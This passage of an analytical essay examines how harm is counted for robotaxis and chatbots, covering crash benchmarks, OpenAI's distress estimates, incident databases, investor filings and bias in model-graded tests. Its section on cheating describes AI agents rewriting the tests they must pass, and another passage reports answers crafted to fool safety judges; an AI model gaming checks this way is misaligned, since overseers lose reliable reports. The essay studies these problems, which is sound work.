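| One per 200,000 miles | US average, including unreported minor collisions | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Replacing the national police benchmark with the local one removes over 40 percent of the apparent gap, because city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways. A bigger problem with both benchmarks is that human drivers seldom call the police about scrapes, while Tesla had to report those its cars were in. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 percent of the driverless-car crashes they examined were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them.

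If the same 22 percent share applied to Tesla, about three of its crashes would qualify, compared with 2.8 expected for human drivers in Austin. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to three times the human rate. Tesla's share may also be higher than 22 percent, because that figure comes from years when companies reported more trivial contacts. The data therefore don't show that Tesla's robotaxis were nine times worse than human drivers, or that they were equally safe.

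The benchmark of 229,000 miles is a closer match because it includes minor collisions, though Tesla's customers presumably drive partly on freeways. A fourfold gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could partly reflect differences in roads and in what counts as a minor collision, as well as errors in the guessed mileage.

### What Tesla had withheld

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems that withheld every crash narrative. The company argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public, because competitors could use them to assess its progress. In May 2026 it refiled the reports with the narratives visible, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* published all the narratives.

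Fifteen of the 17 crashes happened before February 2026, but EVXL had counted 14. The missing one appears to be a January crash in which a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a construction barricade. With 15 crashes, the rate becomes one per 53,000 miles.

In eight of the 17 crashes, somebody else hit the Tesla, and in one a dog ran into it. In the other eight, the Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle. Remote operators were driving in two of these. Another was the crash that EVXL had described as hitting a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla said that uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, which then touched a kerb as the car pulled over. In the remaining five, the software drove into a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck.

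Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. That is correct if the remote operators' crashes don't count against it, which leaves the system at fault in five or six of the 17. But Tesla supplies the remote operators along with the software, so a passenger might reasonably blame Tesla for seven or eight. Excluding crashes caused by other drivers before comparing Tesla with the human benchmarks would be wrong, because the benchmarks also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

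Withholding the narratives probably hurt Tesla's reputation. EVXL described one crash from July 2025 as a collision "into an SUV", but according to Tesla, the SUV ran into the back of the robotaxi. Tesla first reported that crash as property damage only and later added that someone had gone to hospital. The order requires such updates, so the change is not evidence of concealment. Still, Tesla wrote all 17 accounts, and checking them would require video or police reports.

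All 17 cars had a safety monitor on board. If monitors prevented some crashes, the count understates how often the software would crash without them. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported four more Tesla crash filings in July, one classed as a remote-operator collision. By October, Tesla's fleet had grown to about 1,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

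### Tesla's safety report on supervised driving

Tesla publishes separate safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system that customers use in their own cars. Its executives have called driving with the system "10x safer", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has shown a chart claiming 85 percent fewer crashes. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four main objections:

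- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with all cars on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
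- It relied on data that the cars transmit, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

The first choice the senators object to could by itself create a large false advantage. Suppose that human drivers have ten tow-away crashes in a certain number of miles, and that airbags deploy in four of them. A system exactly as safe as those drivers would also have four airbag crashes, and would appear 60 percent safer if those four were compared with the drivers' ten tow-away crashes. The other three choices would favour Tesla too. The senators want stricter regulation, and their letter doesn't estimate how much of the claimed advantage would remain after a fair comparison. The letter undermines Tesla's figures but doesn't show that the system is more dangerous than a human driver.

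The letter also complains that Tesla regularly withholds details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving. The problem continued after Tesla released the robotaxi narratives. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the crashes from federal records that were still partly redacted.

### Waymo's comparisons and the unreported human crashes

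Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had logged 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Its own researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two of these studies, both led by Kristofer Kusano. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

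Waymo's researchers had to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. One method is to estimate the missing crashes and add them to the human side:

corrected human rate = police-reported rate / share of crashes reported to police

Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of all US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Correcting for this more than doubles the crash rate for human drivers but raises their injury crash rate by only about half.

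Teoh and colleagues instead removed the driverless cars' minor crashes. In their data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The rates below, per million miles, show how much the choice matters. The second row assumes that police hear of exactly half of human crashes.

| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
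| All Waymo reports, police-reported human crashes | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| All Waymo reports, human rate doubled | 7.45 | 8.12 | 8% lower |
| Only Waymo crashes a person might report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The first comparison is plainly unfair to Waymo. The second may be too, because it assumes that people's unreported crashes are as trivial as the contacts Waymo had to report. People may well forget a scratched bumper when asked about past accidents. The third comparison avoids this assumption but depends on somebody's judgment of each crash.

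### The insurance institute's recount

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records, many of them duplicates, and reduced them to 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while the automation was off, along with two that had no usable narrative. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. Sixty-four of these involved a driverless Waymo.

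The 68 percent reduction has an interval of 60 to 75 percent, which accounts for chance but not for misjudged narratives. If Teoh and colleagues had counted only the "yes" answers, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88 percent below the human one. The two rates would be equal if they had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they rejected. Federal records mention police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they rejected across all companies. Adding 16 percent of Waymo's rejected crashes to its count would still leave its rate 44 percent below the human one.

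Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The San Francisco comparison is rougher than the others because the human figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, based on 14 Waymo crashes. This is partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. To be cautious, we can assume that the empty cars' crashes would have hurt people as often as the others, and count every Waymo crash of unknown severity as an injury crash. Waymo's rate is then 0.58 per million miles, still 61 percent below the human rate of 1.49.

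The study can't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The cars had no fatal crashes in these 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one.

The recount replaced Waymo's judgment of its crashes but still relied on the company's crash narratives and mileage, though Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold to erase the difference. Two of the three researchers had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. That isn't a reason to reject the result, but it makes the institute less independent of Waymo than it seems. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

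### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims come from people with the opposite stake. People whose cars are damaged by a robotaxi want money, and Waymo can't stop them from filing claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes a 2024 study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared only with human drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer safety equipment doesn't explain them.

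There were only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate. With so few claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent. Waymo published the study, and four of its six authors had also worked on the company's crash comparisons. Counting claims also misses most crashes in which the other driver was clearly to blame, as well as any that a company settles without its insurer.

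The most recent check does not require mileage data. Jang compared what share of crashes belonged to each type for driverless cars and for human drivers, using a language model to sort the federal narratives into the categories used in police data. Jang then repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that held under all of them.

Two types of crash made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The share involving no other vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large, and the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The second result is less certain because the federal data offer no good way to check how accurately the model identified such turns. Neither result shows that driverless cars crash less often, since a type's share can also be smaller because other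 types are more common.

In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. If driverless cars got hit more often because they braked abruptly, the ratio would make them look safer than they are. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although that difference could be due to chance.

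Jang also found evidence that the companies' wording affects the labels. The separate data fields list the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 of the crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the narratives. Jang therefore used the data fields for the rear-end comparison. The companies fill in these fields too, but have less choice of wording there.

### Why serious outcomes are harder to shade

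A company has to estimate whether a dented door will cost more than $1,000 to repair, and often nobody else checks the estimate. The company can report whether an airbag deployed without making such an estimate. A serious injury usually creates hospital and police records that the company doesn't control, and the victim may sue. The rules for reporting deaths, hospital trips and airbags stayed broadly the same in 2025, so those counts are easier to compare over time than counts of scrapes.

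Companies can still describe a serious crash in a way that favors them. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise because the company had not fully reported what happened. But the crash became public, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023.

Some measures of crash severity are better than others. Operators tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed towing, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When any tow makes a crash count as serious, reversing accidents look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none remain in the sample when only the other vehicle's tow counts. Injury counts need an adjustment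 for empty cars, which explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone. Airbag deployments need less interpretation, but they are so rare that detecting a difference takes many more miles.

Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes is the finding that holds up best when the labeler and definition change. Figures from the company's researchers, the insurance institute and people filing claims all show a lower rate, although all three comparisons use Waymo's mileage. The size of the reduction in all crashes is much less certain. The injury result applies only to the cities and years studied and can't be extended to other companies. Cruise, for example, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to police, but without usable mileage nobody can tell whether that was many or few. Tesla's ratios of four and nine are unreliable because they change with the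 benchmark and depend on someone else's guess at the mileage.

These counts leave out dangerous driving when nothing gets hit. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 Waymo cars. Waymo had changed its software to stop them from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of them doing so continued. NHTSA is also considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones, though no crashes are on file. In May the agency had declined to make companies report near misses, saying it would add to their workload.

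## Measuring harm from chatbots and other AI systems

Usually only the user and the company that runs the chatbot have a record of a conversation, whereas police and insurers keep records of car crashes that the carmaker can't edit. Counts of harm from chatbots therefore come from companies that search their users' conversations, from outsiders who collect incidents (mostly from the news), and from testers who send prompts to a model and grade what it does.

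| Source | Who labels the cases | Gain from a low number | Gain from a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tallies | The company, under its own definition | Fewer lawsuits and rules, a better price for its shares | Little |
| Incident databases | Volunteer contributors, editors, language models | Little | Attention and funding |
| Developers' own tests | Usually the developer's grading software | Sales, permission to release the model | Little |
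| Outside tests | The tester or the tester's software | Continued access, if the developer grants it | Publicity, customers, support for regulation |

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table multiplies each share by the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced earlier that month.

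| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, implicit signs included |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The rows also count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been ill without it, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the 0.07 percent figure doesn't separate psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

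The definitions are narrower than the headlines suggested. The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who only hinted. OpenAI's guidelines treat an isolated delusion as less severe than psychosis, so the 560,000 may not include a user who is convinced that ChatGPT is conscious but is otherwise well.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like and used a detection system to flag matches. It acknowledged that catching a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms, but it did not publish how often the system misses them or flags others by mistake. These error rates matter a great deal for something this rare. Suppose the system catches 80 percent of users who show these signs and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. A flagged share of 0.07 percent would then mean about 600,000 people showed the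 signs. If it wrongly flags five in 10,000, the same share would mean only about 200,000 did.

Automatic detection also misses cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny team reading ChatGPT messages at OpenAI cannot keep up with the disturbing ones either.

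More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, and they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable. They were not judging whether users were ill, so their agreement is no evidence for the 0.07 percent figure. The agreement is also only moderate, since two clinicians who each rejected half of the answers at random would agree 50 percent of the time.

OpenAI has a stake in a low figure. A California family sued it in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed it over user safety as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Publishing a figure of more than a million people a week was somewhat against its interest, which is a reason to take the order of magnitude seriously, but its claims of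 improvement deserve more suspicion.

### How much did the answers improve?

OpenAI announced the estimates together with a new version of GPT-5, which it said gave 65 to 80 percent fewer undesirable answers in these conversations. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence for this claim. The middle column below is calculated from OpenAI's test scores.

| Reduction in bad answers | Judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Judged by software on hard tests, compared with GPT-5 of August 2025 | OpenAI's estimate for real use, compared with GPT-5 of August 2025 |
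|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% | 80% |

The clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, they found the smallest improvement in every row. The design of the hard tests favored the new model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Another model that was no better overall would fail on different cases, so it would score higher than the old one on these tests. Language models graded the answers against OpenAI's own policies.

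An outside lab at MIT also found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, according to a New York Times story reposted as MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The lab had some connection to OpenAI, having earlier worked with it on a study of heavy users.

OpenAI warned that error rates on the hard tests are not typical of real use, but people have treated them as if they were. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time. That figure seems to come from the new model's score of 91 percent on the hard suicide test, which measured compliance with all of OpenAI's desired behaviors.

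Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, made a similar leap. To estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, they applied the 0.15 percent to all chatbots in 2024 and 2025, then multiplied by failure rates from OpenAI's hard tests: 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent for the next two months and 8 percent after that. This gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, both of which are probably much too high.

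Mengesha and colleagues put more weight on the trend. Relevant conversations tripled while bad ones grew only 1.7-fold, so the average conversation became safer even as total harm rose. Their model gave this reading a weight of 59 percent. But they assumed the same rate of 0.15 percent in both years, so the growth in conversations only reflects the growth in users, and the falling failure rate comes directly from OpenAI's test scores. The estimate can't be used to check OpenAI, because it depends on the company's labels at every step.

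Nobody has better data on the trend. OpenAI at first searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a copy of the same New York Times story. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In May, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent on internal tests. OpenAI gave no starting score, so this could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. It also gave no new estimate of how many users are affected.

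### Lawsuits, patients and chat logs

Lawsuits make individual conversations public, but both sides choose what to show. OpenAI (2025) said that the Raine family's complaint quoted selected portions of Adam's chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check that objection.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) surveyed chatbot users and people who knew them, and collected 185 reports of mental health harm. The researchers classed 102 as involving delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. About a third described earlier mental illness. People chose whether to respond, so the survey can show what such harm looks like but not how common it is. Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025, which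 could reflect the chatbots of that time or the heavy press coverage.

Hospitals treat people who never fill in a survey. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical center where 61 percent of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. An incident database would miss such patients unless the news covered them, and OpenAI can't tell from a chat that someone later went to hospital.

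*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 4,761 conversations from 19 users, about 391,000 messages in all. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a few very long conversations held most of the text. A labeler who reads isolated messages, or a random sample of conversations, could easily miss how a delusion grew. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots using real transcripts from 18 such users and uses a language model to judge which harmful behaviors appear.

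OpenAI also funds outside work in this field. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, more than 1,000 applicants sought a share of up to $2 million. The money could pay for useful studies, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI.

### Two databases that depend on the news

Public incident databases don't need a company's cooperation. Mengesha and colleagues compared the two best-known ones. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 and also listed 5,312 hazards that had caused no harm. Most of the sixfold difference in incidents comes from how the two databases collect cases.

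Volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what to accept. The database has received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. It ranks these contributors on a leaderboard, which gives them a small stake in finding more incidents. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them. It groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so it can count a lawsuit filed months after a death as a second incident.

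Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot cases involving suicide or self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three separate cases remained. Of the 12 matching entries in the much smaller AI Incident Database, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were broad stories, including one about OpenAI's own estimates. Counting the people in those broad stories would have raised the database's total from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

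After removing duplicates, researchers could use the overlap between the databases for a capture-recapture estimate, but only of the incidents that journalists report. Suppose AI systems cause 100,000 harms and the press covers 5,000 of them. One database records 1,000 of those and the other 3,000, with 600 in common. The formula gives 1,000 × 3,000 / 600 = 5,000, which leaves out the 95,000 harms that the press didn't cover. In practice, the estimate for reported incidents would probably be too low, because a dramatic story in English is likely to reach both databases. Failing to match two entries for the same event would raise the estimate.

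The overlap could still show which kinds of reported harm one database tends to miss. To learn about unreported harm, researchers would need a list that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or complaints to regulators.

### What companies told their investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose serious risks to investors in their filings, and can be sued for misleading them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings had warned of the harms that later occurred.

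They merged the two databases above with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, which gave 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed the AI systems involved. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned that type of risk.

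Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with an annual filing in force beforehand and another regular filing afterwards. They fell into four groups:

| Type of risk in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Disclosed only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

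The companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent. When an incident involved a type of risk they had already disclosed, 88 percent of the time they left the passage about that risk unchanged or revised it only in general terms. Their stake helps explain this, because a general warning protects a company against investors who later say it misled them, while describing a particular incident could help people who sue over the harm.

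Companies' filings never mentioned the type of risk behind 33 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but the figure was 98 percent for harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Its filings didn't mention the type of harm caused when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 percent. Chance doesn't explain the gap between the two categories. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types among each company's incidents, about 29 percent of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1 percent in the real data.

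The share of incidents with an undisclosed type fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. The drop is weak evidence of progress because the test for disclosure is easy to pass. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, and such sentences have become common. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025.

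The 50 percent figure also depends on how finely one divides the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, 42 percent of incidents had no matching disclosure. When a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26 percent had none. Two reviewers confirmed 89 of 94 sampled matches. A second Claude model mostly agreed with the first about the type of risk, but related models may share mistakes. The close agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents is therefore better evidence.

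A company that doesn't disclose a harm hasn't necessarily broken the law, because it has to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. One injured worker may not matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon or Apple. The study also relies on databases that depend on news coverage, and it leaves out private companies. One of these, OpenAI, has more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, so its planned share sale would bring a large part of the omitted incidents under these disclosure rules.

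### Whoever grades the test affects the score

A test score such as "5 percent of answers were harmful" depends on how bad an answer must be for the judge to count it as harmful. Developers gain when few answers qualify, while testers who publish failures gain when many do.

A score can also depend on the test's conditions, as the dispute over ChatGPT's version for teenagers shows. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media, through its testing arm, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" after more than 4,000 prompts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take several hours, so most of the tests may have ended before alerts were on. Common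 Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced alerts, according to a summary of a Reuters report in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026).

OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the missing alerts, but not for those on accounts that had been linked long enough. The two sides could have avoided much of the argument by agreeing beforehand on how long to wait. OpenAI could also settle it with its own records, but as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes, the company hasn't disclosed how often its alerts fail. OpenAI's report on teenagers, released on the same day as the assessment, instead gave usage figures, including an average of less than 15 minutes a day.

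Most large tests use a language model as the judge, and its error rate can change with the style of an answer. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Francisco Eiras and colleagues found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful answers missed by common safety judges by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and a judge normally misses 10 of them. After a change that large, it would miss 34, and the reported rate would drop from 9.0 to 6.6 percent, ignoring false alarms. A developer could cause this drop by accident by training its model to write differently. When answers were written to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe.

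A judge may also favor its own model. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own summaries of news articles. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also rated it more highly. Those models are now old, and preferring one's own summary is not the same as excusing one's own dangerous answer. But anyone can check for the problem by having two companies' models judge both sets of answers. These figures are invented:

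| Share judged harmful | Company A's model | Company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge built on A's model | 6% | 9% |
| Judge built on B's model | 10% | 9% |

A's judge rates A's model three points safer than B's model, while B's judge rates A's model one point more harmful than B's. The table can't show which judge is wrong, so people would have to label a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

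### Rates of cheating

Testers also measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks, which requires a rule for telling cheating from a permitted shortcut. An agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass is plainly cheating. An agent that finds the answer online when nobody has forbidden it is a harder case, and changing how the rule treats it could change several models' scores. The number of scenarios also matters. If a test has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4 percent. A single scenario could therefore account for a gap of three or four points between two models, but not a gap of 50.

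The tester may also have a business interest in the result. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, sells tools and tests that protect AI systems, so alarming results help its business. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan should disclose this link alongside any results it publishes about OpenAI's models or their rivals, although the link is not evidence of favoritism.

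### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see only a model's answers. A developer can instead let evaluators work inside the company, but the value of their reports then depends on what they may see and whether the company can block or delay publication. Admitting several organisations makes it more likely that one will notice what another missed. A company that can't veto a report can still hide a bad result if it can redact the text. If it removes a number, the evaluator should at least be able to say so and to say whether the number would change the conclusion.

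Evaluators inside a company have a stake of their own, because their access depends on its goodwill. Giving them access for a fixed term that the company can't cut short would reduce the pressure to please it. To check a figure such as OpenAI's 0.07 percent, an evaluator would need to sample and read users' conversations, not just test the model.

### A minimum design for counting harm

A credible count would start with a published definition, fixed before anyone sees the data. The definition would state which signs of harm qualify, whether implicit ones count, and whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a person. An evaluator from outside the company would then draw a random sample of users and read each person's conversations over a set period, since a slow decline may not be visible in isolated messages.

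Two teams with opposed stakes would label every sampled user. The company could choose one group of clinicians, and the states investigating it could choose the other. Neither team would know which model the person used or whether the company's system had flagged the person's conversations, because labelers tend to confirm a flag they can see. Someone outside the dispute would decide the cases where the teams disagreed. Relabeling the same set of cases in later years would show whether the labeling standard had changed.

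For something this rare, a simple random sample would be wasteful. Among 20,000 users, only about 14 would show the signs that OpenAI estimated at 0.07 percent. It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged users separately. Suppose the teams confirm 600 of 1,000 flagged users, and find two more cases among 20,000 users whom the system didn't flag. The estimate is then

flagged: 560,000 × 0.6 = 336,000

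unflagged: 800 million × 2 / 20,000 = 80,000

That makes 416,000 people in total. But the second number is based on only two cases and could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 290,000, so the total could be anywhere from roughly 346,000 to 626,000, even before allowing for error in the first number. Most of the uncertainty comes from the users the system missed, whom a company is least likely to examine on its own.

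The conversations are also among the most private records a company holds, so the teams should read them on the company's premises, with names removed, and publish only totals, error rates and the share of cases they disagreed on.

This design measures how many users are in distress but can't show how many of them the chatbot made worse. To estimate the chatbot's effect, a company could give a new model to a random half of its users first. If the same blind labelers later found fewer delusions in that half, the difference would be due to the model, because the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance.
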